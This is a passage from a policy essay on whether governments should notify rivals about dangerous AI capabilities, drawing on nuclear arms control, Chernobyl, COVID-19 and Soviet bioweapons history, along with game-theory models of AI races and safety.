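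By 1969 the United States had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that summer that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". Many leaders already suspected this, and Egypt's president had warned in 1960 of a future Israeli arsenal. But American officials hoped enough doubt would remain to discourage other countries from building their own nuclear weapons.

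A public statement that a Chinese or American model had crossed a dangerous threshold could have similar effects. It might push other governments to start programs they had put off, and it could force a leader who preferred quiet technical discussion to announce a response.

Official acknowledgement also prevents the reporting government from later denying the incident and the recipient from claiming that it didn't know. If the recipient then leaves its hospitals unprotected and an attack follows, its own citizens may ask why.

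A hint would preserve some deniability. In a study described by the Association for Psychological Science, participants read about people who made a bribe, a threat or a sexual advance, either openly or by innuendo. They were then asked what each character knew, with questions that added layers such as "does she know that he knows?" Their certainty fell with each layer when the speaker had hinted, but not when the speaker had been blunt. By the same logic, an American diplomat who remarked that this would be a good month to check hospital networks might get a flaw fixed without admitting that an American model had found it. The remark would be a poor basis for a joint pause, because neither side could be sure how the other had understood it.

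The sender also risks showing the rival that its spies are reliable. Suppose Chinese analysts have a new source inside an American company and think there is a 50% chance that the source is genuine. Assume that a genuine source is always right and a fake one is right 20% of the time. If an American warning confirms one of the source's reports, the chance that the source is genuine rises to 83%. The analysts' confidence in each of its other reports, such as one on how the company trained the model, rises from 60% to 87%, even if the warning didn't mention training.

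The recipient's reaction can also reveal information to the sender. If the recipient shows little surprise, as Stalin did when Truman mentioned a new weapon at Potsdam in 1945, the sender may suspect that the recipient already knew.

### When private knowledge is enough

Whether official word matters depends on whether the recipient needs anyone else to act.

| What the recipient wants to do | Is private knowledge enough? | Reason |
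|---|---|---|
| Patch its own ministries' computers | Usually | The repair works whatever the sender does |
| Get hospitals and banks to patch theirs | Often not | It can't circulate a spy's report widely |
| Sabotage the sender's data center | Yes | It benefits from surprise |
| Stand down after an AI agent's break-in | Partly | It can stand down alone, but the sender may still expect retaliation |
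| Pause a kind of test together with the sender | Usually not | Each side wants to know that the other will pause |

Common knowledge can't produce a joint pause if either side would rather cheat. In the electronic mail game, a government gets 0 if it carries on while the other pauses. If it got 4 instead, because it gained a lead, it would prefer carrying on to a joint pause, which gives it only 2. Each government would then carry on whatever it expected the other to do, even if they had discussed the danger face to face. A joint pause would also require inspections or penalties. Many people who doubt that Washington and Beijing could agree on a pause probably have this situation in mind, and official warnings alone would not resolve their doubts.

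The recipient may also doubt the warning. An official message makes it common knowledge that the sender has made a claim, but the claim could still be false. Official word is most useful for joint action when the recipient's spies have already confirmed the claim, even though it then adds almost no information, measured in bits.

### Does a confidential message create common knowledge?

Strictly speaking, a message that might get lost never creates common knowledge. But governments can manage with something close to it. *Beyond unison*, a paper on people making music together, summarizes formal work on "common p-belief". A fact is common p-belief when everyone thinks it is at least p likely to be true, everyone thinks it at least p likely that everyone thinks so, and so on. If p is close to 1, people can behave almost as they would with common knowledge.

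A single warning sent through a channel that loses 1% of messages can achieve this. Once the warning arrives, the recipient knows its content and the sender is 99% sure that the recipient has it. In Rubinstein's game, by contrast, a government that has not yet received confirmation of its last message is only about 50% sure that the message arrived.

An ordinary email would fall well short because the sender may not know whether anyone has read it. OpenAI had this problem after it emailed Australia about the Medicare breach. A hotline with officers on duty who must acknowledge each message would solve most of that problem. A meeting would be better still, because each side can see that the other is listening. Chwe makes the same point about people who sit facing each other in a circle.

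The Israeli case shows that a confidential understanding can support joint restraint. When Prime Minister Golda Meir visited Washington in September 1969, the two governments agreed to hide Israel's nuclear status from the rest of the world, though they could discuss it openly with each other. Israel would not test or announce a weapon, and Nixon probably promised not to press it to give up the program. But Israel was friendly and relied on American support, and both sides would have noticed a nuclear test or an announcement. If Washington and Beijing secretly agreed to pause an AI test, neither could easily see whether the other had complied.

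A government also consists of many people. If the ministry that runs a hotline doesn't tell the armed forces, generals may still treat a reported accident as an attack. A pause would require the companies that run the tests to know too, and each additional person who knows makes a leak more likely. If a confidential warning leaked, leaders could face the public pressure they had tried to avoid and questions about why they had kept it secret.

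## What did official notices add in arms control, nuclear accidents and epidemics?

Governments have notified each other of weapons, accidents and diseases for generations, so past notices offer some evidence of what an AI warning would add. In five cases, archives, inquiries and defectors have revealed fairly well what the recipient already knew, what the notice added, how late it came and whether anyone believed it. These cases are well known partly because something went wrong or a secret came out, so they aren't a representative sample.

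### What Truman told Stalin at Potsdam

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on July 16, 1945. Eight days later, at the Potsdam conference, President Harry Truman told Joseph Stalin, as casually as he could, that the United States had a "new weapon of unusual destructive force." According to the US Department of Energy, Stalin showed little interest. In a different account, quoted in a document from the National Security Archive, a Washington research group, Secretary of State James Byrnes recalled that the conversation lasted no more than a minute and that Truman also said the United States had decided to use the weapon against Japan.

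Truman thought Stalin had missed the hint. "He didn't realize what I was talking about!" he wrote on the back of a photograph now in the Truman Library. But thanks to Soviet spies, Stalin had known about the bomb project three years before Truman did, as the Department of Energy's *Potsdam Note* explains. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had given the Soviets a description of the plutonium bomb.

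Truman told Stalin nothing new about the weapon. Stalin already knew it existed, and Truman didn't explain how it worked, which Stalin's spies were finding out anyway. If Byrnes remembered correctly, Truman also made a statement about Japan that may have been new to Stalin, 13 days before the bombing of Hiroshima.

Truman's advisers had another reason for wanting him to mention the bomb. A book extract from the publisher Macmillan quotes minutes from July 4 in which Secretary of War Henry Stimson worried that using the bomb soon after a conference where nobody had mentioned it would harm frankness among the Allies. Truman's hint did little to address this concern, because Stalin knew enough to notice what Truman had left out. The warning may mainly have shown him how much the Americans wanted to hide.

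### Nearly six messages a day under New START

The New START treaty, in force from February 2011 to February 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. Both countries already watched each other with satellites and other remote methods, known as national technical means, so the treaty's notices could add only what those methods missed.

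By February 1, 2023, the United States and Russia had exchanged 25,449 notifications under New START, or nearly six a day, and carried out 328 inspections. State Department slides list 43 types of notification, for events such as movements of weapons, missile flight tests and the introduction of new types of weapon. For example, each side had to report when a heavy bomber spent more than 24 hours outside its home country, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Hits 1,000 Notifications*. Twice a year, each side also declared how many weapons it had, where they were and how many warheads it had deployed.

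Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes the kind that checked warheads:

1. The inspectors visited a missile or submarine base.
2. The hosts declared how many reentry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads, sat on each deployed missile there.
3. The inspectors chose one missile and counted for themselves.

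Inspectors could check up to ten randomly chosen missiles a year. If a country had put undeclared warheads on a fifth of its missiles, ten checks would have had an 89% chance of finding at least one violation. If it had cheated on only one missile in 20, the chance would have been 40%. The inspections were therefore better at deterring large violations than small ones.

The State Department told Congress that these measures supplied information that national technical means couldn't provide on their own. A satellite can photograph a missile silo or a submarine but can't show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, said in the Washington Examiner's *America's nuclear commander defends deterrence* that verification gave him insight into "exactly what they're doing." Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that an earlier commander,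 General Kevin Chilton, told senators that without the treaty the United States would have to rely solely on intelligence estimates.

Both generals were defending the treaty, and the State Department was accusing Russia of violating it, so all three had reason to stress how useful the notices were. But their claim about warheads is easy to believe, because satellite cameras can't see inside a missile.

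Some notices also made satellites more useful, much as the spies in the earlier example could use a warning to choose which of ten companies to watch. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left its factory at Votkinsk, so the Americans knew when to look, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. American satellites could then help track the missile, which also carried a unique identifier.

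### What Washington lost when the messages stopped

New START shut down in stages, which makes it possible to see roughly what each part had contributed.

| Period | Inspections | Russian notifications | What Americans could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2011 to March 2020 | Yes | Yes | They could check declared warhead numbers on the spot |
| April 2020 to February 2023 | No | Yes | Outside experts judged verification adequate, at least in the first year |
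| March 2023 to February 2026 | No | No | Russia had no large excess of warheads in 2024, but may have had a small one |

The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*, notifications and national technical means were still adequate to verify the treaty. Russian President Vladimir Putin later suspended Russia's participation, and Russia stopped sending data and notifications on February 28, 2023. In response, the United States withheld its own data and, from June 1, its notifications.

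The State Department concluded with high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits in 2024. But Russia was probably close to the 1,550-warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number at times. The Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023) had predicted that both sides would keep counting missiles, launchers and bombers fairly well from a distance but lose confidence about warheads.

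Washington could tell from satellites that Russia wasn't doubling its arsenal, but not whether it had 1,540 warheads or 1,560. The claim that notices were redundant was therefore true only for large changes. The State Department admitted that even a full return to notices and inspections wouldn't have removed all the uncertainty, but it called the information they provided "uniquely valuable".

The State Department (2023) said that the United States still notified Russia of long-range missile launches under a 1988 agreement and of major exercises under a 1989 agreement. Russia's early-warning satellites can detect a launch without a notice, but they can't immediately show that it is only a test, so the most useful information in the notice is the sender's intention.

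New START expired on February 5, 2026. Six days later, Russian officials said that Russia would observe the main limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). Washington now has to judge that promise without declarations or inspections. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* predicts that their loss will hinder both countries' intelligence services more as the years pass. The treaty also barred each side from interfering with the other's national technical means, so official cooperation had protected the satellites that each side used to monitor the other independently.

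### What Swedish instruments revealed about Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at the Soviet nuclear plant in Chernobyl exploded at 1:23 a.m. on April 26, 1986. Radiation began to rise at some Swedish monitoring stations on April 27, but the alarm came only the next morning, when detectors at the gate of Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant went off as employees were leaving. The plant's operators thought the leak might be their own and sent home everyone they didn't need to keep it running.

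The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) describes how Swedish scientists found the real source within hours. The country's defense research institute had a network of air filters for detecting nuclear tests. At 12:15 the institute heard of the presumed release at Forsmark and analyzed the latest filter from Stockholm. The proportions of radioactive substances indicated a reactor accident. Weather data showed the air had come from the western Soviet Union, and by about 1:00 p.m. the scientists had five candidate sites, including Chernobyl.

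The fallout also contained substances that suggested high temperatures and burning graphite, Salo notes in *Information exchange after Chernobyl*, a 1986 article in the IAEA's bulletin. Two of the five sites, Rovno and Novovoronezh, had no graphite reactors, so this evidence could have cut the list to three.

When Scandinavian officials asked Moscow for an explanation, Soviet officials denied for six hours that anything had happened, according to Time. At 9:00 p.m. Moscow time, a Soviet television newsreader read a four-sentence statement that reported damage to one reactor at Chernobyl but gave no cause and no estimate of how much radioactive material had escaped.

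The Soviet announcement told the Swedes that the accident was at Chernobyl. If they had considered all five possible sites equally likely, this gave them 2.3 bits of information, or 1.6 bits if they had already ruled out two of the sites. The announcement came about six hours after they had worked out that a Soviet reactor was probably to blame, so it gave them no advance notice. A message on the morning of April 26 could have reached Sweden about a day before the radioactive cloud and prevented the evacuation of the Forsmark nuclear plant.

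The United States had watched Soviet nuclear sites for decades, but it learned of the Chernobyl accident only after radioactivity was detected in the air over Scandinavia. Savranskaya (2020), in *Top Secret Chernobyl*, describes a declassified memo showing that the CIA learned of the accident on April 28, first from Sweden and then from the Soviet announcement.

### What only Moscow could explain

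The Los Angeles Times' *Secrecy Shrouds Extent of Loss* reported that almost a week after the explosion, top Western officials couldn't say whether it had killed two people or 2,000, or contaminated a few acres or thousands of square miles. American experts were working from satellite photographs, tourists' accounts and scraps of data, some of it misleading.

They also got the cause wrong. The CIA's *TWO ARTICLES ON CHERNOBYL (2 MAY 1986 NID)* (1986), a briefing for American leaders, said the reactor had apparently lost power and then coolant, probably over several hours. The CIA's *Chernobyl’* (1987), written after Soviet specialists had described the accident to the IAEA, gives a different account. The operators were testing whether a slowing turbine could supply electricity until the emergency generators started. The pumps connected to it slowed too, so less cooling water flowed and more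 of it boiled. In that type of reactor, extra steam could raise the power, which boiled still more water. The process ran out of control before the operators could shut the reactor down.

Moscow supplied the facts slowly. It began sending the IAEA daily radiation readings from seven stations on May 9, 13 days after the Chernobyl explosion. It explained the cause at a meeting in Vienna on August 25–29. Physics Today's *Soviets Assess Cause of Chernobyl Accident* (1986) called the Soviet report "very frank", though the report placed heavy blame on the operators.

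The full explanation took even longer. On July 3, the head of the Soviet investigation had told the Politburo, the country's top leadership, that reactors of this type were "potentially dangerous" by design. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* noted at the time that the report in Vienna admitted some of this. But the IAEA's safety advisers did not shift the emphasis of their explanation from the operators to the control rods and safety systems until 1992, after Soviet studies had provided new information.

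Moscow couldn't have explained everything on the first day even if it had wanted to. According to the CIA's later paper, Soviet leaders thought such an accident was impossible, so at first they didn't believe the plant's staff. They understood the scale of the accident only when experts arrived and saw pieces of the reactor core lying on the ground.

The early secrecy also made true statements hard to believe. In early May the Soviets said that two people had died, which was correct at the time; most of the 31 deaths the CIA later counted came in the following weeks. But they also denied that anyone had serious radiation injuries while accepting help from an American expert in bone marrow transplants, which are a last resort for people who have received lethal doses. A reader of the CIA's briefing had good reason to doubt both the death count and the denial.

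On September 26, 1986, five months after the explosion, the IAEA's member states adopted a treaty on reporting nuclear accidents. The United Nations' *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1987) requires a state to notify, directly or through the IAEA, the countries that an accident could affect. The state must report where and when the accident happened, its known or assumed cause, what the release contains and how it is likely to develop. Another country could learn little of this from its own air filters.

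The convention hasn't always worked. In fall 2017, stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear complex. Russia denied that the complex was the source. Outsiders found the likely region without help, but they still have no official account of what happened there.

### Who hears about an outbreak first?

David Heymann and Guénaël Rodier of the World Health Organization (WHO) reported in 2001 that news reports, doctors' messages and other informal sources were the first to identify 65% of the outbreaks the WHO recognized.

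Mondor, Brownstein and colleagues (2012), in *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications*, found a lower share. They had enough data to analyze 266 of the 398 outbreaks that the WHO had listed online between 1996 and 2009. Nongovernmental sources were the first to make 103 of the 266 public (39%). The two figures may partly measure different things, because a health ministry can announce an outbreak at home before the WHO hears of it from a newspaper.

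When nongovernmental sources were the first to report an outbreak, it became public after a median of 23 days, compared with 33 when governments were first. The difference could be due to chance. Governments also cut their delay by about 6% a year, which would more than halve it over the whole period. The study supports the modest claim that nongovernmental sources are often first and may be somewhat faster.

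WHO analysts now look for early signs of outbreaks in the news and on social media, then ask for confirmation through official channels, according to the WHO Foundation's *Behind the Scenes at WHO*. Under rules that member states revised in 2005, the WHO can ask a government to verify an unofficial report, and the government has 24 hours to give at least an initial reply.

An early alert can leave the most important questions unanswered. *Beyond early warning* found that scientists learned which animals carried a disease, or whether it spread between people, well after the first alerts. The official network can be slow to supply these facts because doctors in the affected country may not know them yet.

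### The genome of the COVID-19 virus

The first weeks of COVID-19 show how little an informal alert may contain.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 30, 2019 | Notices from Wuhan's health authorities leak online, and ProMED, an email service for disease experts, reports an unexplained pneumonia |
| December 31 | Wuhan's health commission announces 27 cases, and the WHO notices the reports |
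| January 3, 2020 | Chinese officials reply to the WHO's request for information, reporting 44 cases |
| January 5 | A team in Shanghai led by Zhang Yongzhen has the virus's complete genome |
| January 11 | Zhang's team publishes the genome |
| January 12 | China officially shares genome data with the WHO |
| January 20 | A leading Chinese government expert confirms publicly that the virus spreads between people |

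Anyone who read Chinese social media on December 30 could learn that something unusual was happening in Wuhan. But scientists needed a sample from a patient to work out the virus's genome, and in early January only laboratories in China had one. With the genome, scientists elsewhere could design tests and vaccines without a sample. By January 13 the WHO had published instructions for a test developed in Germany, and the American company Moderna had settled on its vaccine design.

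Zhang's team had held the genome for six days, and at least one other Chinese laboratory had most of it in late December. Chinese laboratories' head start wouldn't have lasted much longer, because an infected traveler from Wuhan landed in Thailand on January 8, giving doctors there their own sample.

Official statements also misled people. On January 14, 2020, the WHO passed on a preliminary Chinese finding of no clear evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people. Anyone who trusted it was worse informed than someone who had assumed the worst from the rumors.

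### A weapons program that outsiders missed

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. Soviet officials mostly thought this was a trick. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972, but soon afterward set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that secretly developed them. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

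Western intelligence had some clues about the Soviet biological weapons program. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but Moscow blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Satellites could photograph suspicious buildings, but a plant that grows bacteria for weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines. The West understood the scale of the program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989, about 16 years after Biopreparat was founded.

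Official notices did not make it clearer whether the Soviet Union was developing biological weapons. From 1987, members of the Biological Weapons Convention sent each other annual declarations about their biological research, and the Soviet Union took part while concealing its weapons work. Nobody had the right to inspect its laboratories, so lying carried little risk.

Nixon's announcement was true, but Soviet officials doubted it for 22 years, for reasons like those in the earlier discussion of cheap talk. In December 1991, a Soviet team that included Ken Alibek, deputy head of Biopreparat, visited American sites. Alibek later wrote that he had expected to find a weapons program and found none.

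### Do the cases share a pattern?

The cases only partly support the expectation that outsiders detect that something has happened and insiders explain what it was and why it happened.

| Case | What outsiders found for themselves | What they needed insiders for | When insiders supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potsdam | Nothing without spies | The bomb project and its design | Through spies: the project's existence years earlier, the plutonium bomb's design about a month earlier |
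| New START | Numbers of missiles and bombers | Warheads on each missile | On a schedule, until 2023 |
| Chernobyl | A reactor accident at one of five sites | The site, the cause and the reactor's condition | Within three days for the site, four months for the cause |
| COVID-19 | An unusual pneumonia in Wuhan | The genome, and early evidence of how it spread | At least six days after the genome was complete |
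| Soviet biological weapons | One suspicious leak and some buildings | Proof of the program and its scale | After about 16 years |

The pattern fits Chernobyl and COVID-19 best. Radioactive dust from Chernobyl and news of COVID-19 reached other countries, but outsiders could not get the full explanation from either. The pattern also fits New START fairly well. It does not fit biological weapons, because outsiders never properly detected the program, or Potsdam, because insiders had told Stalin nearly everything before Truman spoke.

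The insiders whose information mattered often did not speak for their governments. Fuchs was a spy and Pasechnik was a defector. Zhang published the genome without official permission, and the authorities closed his laboratory the next day. These cases show that insiders' knowledge is valuable, but they are weaker evidence that only an official channel can deliver it.

Official notices in these fields often came too late to serve as warnings. The Soviet Union confirmed the Chernobyl accident after Sweden had detected it, and China replied to the WHO after the news had leaked. Only New START produced a steady flow of notices on time. It had deadlines, precise definitions and inspectors who could catch a false declaration, but the system stopped when one side decided to leave.

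### Where AI differs

An AI system's crossing of a capability threshold most resembles the Soviet biological weapons program, whose dangerous work happened indoors and looked ordinary from above. Unlike a nuclear accident, it releases no radioactive dust that other states could detect.

An AI model that breaks into a rival's network can leave traces, and investigators might use them to list suspect laboratories, as the Swedes listed suspect reactors. The Swedes could rely on the wind direction to trace the radiation, but the traces of an AI attack can mislead because an AI agent can route it through rented computers in several countries, and a government or criminal group can plant false clues. An official message that admits the incident and explains its cause could therefore be more useful to the rival than Moscow's four-sentence statement on Chernobyl was to Sweden.

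Open-weight models are closer to the COVID-19 case. Once a company publishes a model's weights, foreign testers can examine it without the company's help, just as Thailand's scientists no longer needed a sample from China once they had an infected traveler. Foreign testers may never be able to examine a closed model independently.

Private developers make official notices slower and less certain. The American and Russian armed forces owned the missiles they reported under New START and could order every base to keep records. A government that wants to report an AI incident usually depends on a company to notice it and pass it on. In the Medicare case, most of the delay came before OpenAI told Australia. Public ownership wouldn't remove the problem, since the state owned Chernobyl and the plant's managers still struggled to convince Moscow.

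As a partial solution based on the WHO's practice, an AI agreement could let one government ask the other to confirm a press report or a suspicious intrusion, with a short deadline for the reply. Washington and Beijing wouldn't have to wait for the other side's companies to volunteer everything. A government could still deny the report or say that it was investigating, but a false denial would be risky if the rival already had some evidence.

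AI also changes faster than missile arsenals. The United States and Russia had seven years to reduce their arsenals to New START's limits, so declarations made twice a year stayed reasonably accurate. The best AI models first completed AISI's easier simulated company network in April 2026, and by December they could reliably break into its hardest one. A declaration made in May could have missed almost all of that progress.

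Secrets about AI also don't last as long, because the technology advances quickly. Biopreparat stayed mostly hidden for 16 years, while a dangerous AI model may have a public equivalent within months. A late notice about AI is therefore more likely to be worthless than a late notice about a weapons plant.

Finally, governments know what a warhead is but haven't agreed on what counts as a dangerous AI capability. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry many more. Both sides used the same rule, though, so each knew what the other's number meant. Two governments could similarly agree on a crude hacking test and report every model that passed it.

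## If a warning adds little, does it also do little to speed up a race?

The redundancy claim implies that Washington can safely send Beijing an AI warning, but it also seems to make the warning pointless. A common worry is that a warning would show a rival how far ahead the sender is and make it race harder. If Beijing already knows how advanced American models are, a warning gives it no new reason to hurry. It also gives Beijing no new reason to be careful if Beijing already knows about the danger.

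A warning usually contains two pieces of news, one about the sender's progress and one about a hazard, though both arguments treat it as one. A rival may know either piece without the other.

### A rival can know about the progress and miss the danger

Take a rival for which speeding up its research is worth 10 units if the sender is advanced and nothing otherwise. Speeding up costs 3 units, plus h more if the hazard is real, because a hurried project is more likely to cause an accident. The rival speeds up if:

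10a − 3 − hd > 0

Here a is the rival's probability that the sender is advanced, and d is its probability that the hazard is real. The figures below are invented, but Ding weighs progress against hazard in the same way. Without inside knowledge, the rival puts a at 0.3 and d at 0.2. A warning, or very good spies, would raise a to 0.8 and d to 1.

| What the rival knew before the warning | Effect if the hazard is moderate (h = 4) | Effect if the hazard is severe (h = 6) |
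|---|---|---|
| Neither | Speeds up | No change |
| The progress only | No change; it was already racing | Slows down |
| The hazard only | Speeds up | No change |
| Both | No change; it was already racing | No change |

A warning can speed up or slow down a race even if the rival already knows part of what it reveals. A rival that knew only about a moderate hazard speeds up when it learns about the progress from the warning. A rival that knew only about the progress slows down when it learns that the hazard is severe.

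Even a small update about progress can change this rival's decision. If the hazard is moderate and the rival knows it is real, the rival speeds up once *a* passes 0.7, so a warning that raises *a* from 0.69 to 0.71 is enough to make it speed up.

The example also assumes that people become more cautious when they learn of a hazard, and theorists disagree about that. Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models two players who would both suffer from a catastrophe, whichever of them caused it, so the harm cancels out of the condition that determines when they move. Tan finds a "suicide region" in which rational players deploy a system even though they expect to lose by it, and the region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) similarly finds that companies in a large enough market race toward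 artificial general intelligence even when reaching it has a negative expected value.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a more hopeful result from Fudenberg and Koh (2026). In their model, two companies keep choosing how fast to advance, and a permanent race can be sustained when the risk of disaster is low but not when it is high. One likely reason for the difference is that Tan's players decide when to make one decisive move, while Fudenberg and Koh's can react to each other along the way.

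A warning about a dangerous capability can also make a rival want it. An army, for example, may want a model that can break into power grids. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International...*, warns that leaked test results could guide competitors toward research they hadn't considered promising. Even a rival that knew exactly how advanced the sender was could learn from a warning which skill to pursue.

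### Why ignorant teams take the fewest risks

The best-known model of information in AI races comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI:

1. Each team starts with a capability, c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ.
2. It chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
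3. The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first, so precautions slow a team down.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

With two teams, the safety levels they settle on are as follows, up to a maximum of 1:

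- If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, both choose s = μ/2e.
- If each knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(1 + e).
- If both know everything, the winner's safety level is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in capability.

The next table shows the probability of disaster that follows from these formulas when μ is 1.5.

| Enmity | Neither knows anything | Each knows only its own capability | Both know everything |
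|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 23% | 16% |

The race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because a weak team then doesn't know that it needs to gamble. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners, but a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. If both teams' capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever the other team is close behind, even if both are very capable.

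When enmity is low, though, even a small lead makes the leader feel secure. At e = 0.25, a leader that can see a gap of 0.25 takes full precautions, while a team that can't see its rival takes them only if its own capability is at least 1.25. So public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when the teams don't much mind losing to each other.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues could plausibly say that AI researchers didn't know their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Governments can't return to that ignorance now, so they can only choose between private and public knowledge. In the table, that choice changes the risk by at most 7 points.

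The model also leaves out agreements. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by AI companies to give away a large share of any enormous profits. Such a pledge makes losing the race less painful, which works like lower enmity. If companies with an enmity of 0.8 pledge half the prize to causes they like moderately well, their effective enmity falls to about 0.5. A lead of 0.5, rather than 0.8, is then enough for full safety.

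Bova and colleagues found that when companies know each other's capabilities, there are often more pledges that they would all gain by joining. Better information could therefore make an unmanaged race more dangerous and a deal easier to reach. Governments are unlikely to pledge AI profits to charity, but a promise to share the benefits of AI would work in a similar way.

### What if luck also decides the race?

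In Armstrong's model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, made the outcome uncertain. Two states choose their safety levels as before, and a state whose score is ahead by g wins with probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−mg)

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant, and m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 60% chance of winning when m is 2, 77% when m is 6 and 98% when m is 20.

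When states can see each other's capabilities, those that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close cut corners to win. The incentive to cut corners is strong only if a small lead is worth having. In a simulation with high enmity (0.9) and μ = 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge when m was below about 6 and more dangerous above it.

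Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness helps early in a race, when nobody knows which research will work, and that secrecy is safer near the end. This counts against capability warnings, which governments would send about systems that already work. But openness may add little risk. As m grows without limit, their model approaches Armstrong's, whose formulas give a 49% risk at these values with either kind of knowledge.

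They illustrate the model with cases from the Cold War. Before October 1957, Washington knew that the Soviet Union had a satellite program but underestimated its progress. The launch of Sputnik showed how far the program had got. That news started the race, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite within four months.

The missile example from Emery-Xu and colleagues is less convincing. In 1957 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States began building quickly. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible information about Soviet missiles might have prevented this race. Washington got good information in 1961, when it learned that the Soviets had 4 long-range missiles to its own 40. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Some of these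 may have been on order already, but learning the Soviet number clearly didn't stop the buildup.

In both models, everyone already understands the danger, so neither can show what happens when a message reveals a new hazard. The models also change both sides' knowledge at the same time, while a warning mostly informs the recipient.

### When spies have already revealed part of the answer

Most rivals know more than the models' private case assumes but less than the public case does. Neither model covers this partial knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues mention uncertain knowledge of capabilities only as a possible refinement. Emery-Xu and colleagues' public case covers espionage so good that secrets are impossible, but they leave ordinary spying to future research.

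Armstrong's formula for public knowledge still gives a rough idea if we assume that both sides act as though the best estimate of the gap were certain. Let enmity be 0.5, so the leader is fully safe with a lead of 0.5 or more.

| Gap estimated from spying | Gap after the warning | Risk of disaster before | Risk of disaster after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 20% | 80% |
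| 0.1 | 0.4 | 80% | 20% |

The same correction to the estimate speeds up the race a great deal if the race is close, but not at all if the leader is safely ahead under both the old and the corrected estimates.

The last row may be the most realistic for a warning about an unreleased model. Foreign engineers who can test only released models tend to underestimate what a company has, so a truthful warning would usually make the sender's lead look bigger. In Armstrong's model, a bigger apparent lead makes the race safer, but Ding predicts that a competitor speeds up when it learns that the sender is advanced.

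The disagreement comes from Ding's assumption that the competitor can still catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports Ding's view, as its title indicates. Most estimates put Chinese models less than a year behind American ones, which probably looks like a gap China can close. A warning that made the gap look slightly larger could therefore lead Beijing to speed up, while one that made it look like five years might not.

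Partial knowledge also makes it harder for both sides to slow down. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), companies that face a high risk of disaster want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they can't reliably see whether a rival has stopped, the result is a war of attrition, in which each side holds out hoping the other will quit first. Fudenberg and Koh likewise found that hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slower pace. Ding also cites a 2026 paper by Biais and colleagues among those that trace risk-taking and restraint to what competitors can't observe.

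A government that worries only about provoking its rival might keep quiet to avoid revealing its lead. These results suggest that the rival would then have to guess whether the government was still racing, and might keep racing to be safe.

### Naming the danger without describing the model

The sender can influence which kind of news its warning carries. Compare two invented messages about the same discovery:

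> A widely used file-transfer program has a flaw that lets an attacker take control of the server. Install the attached patch within ten days, and keep the program disconnected from the internet until you do.

> One of our companies has a model that scored 94% on a test of advanced hacking after a new kind of training. It has found a serious flaw in a widely used file-transfer program.

A hospital can act on the first message but can do little with the second, while a competing AI laboratory would much rather have the second.

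When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it divided the information oddly between private disclosures and the public announcement. According to Ding, the company sent details of unrepaired flaws through coordinated disclosure, which gives a program's makers time to fix a flaw before the public hears of it, and started Project Glasswing to help defenders patch their systems. Nobody needed the benchmark summaries in the public announcement to repair anything, though they may have persuaded software makers to take the problem seriously.

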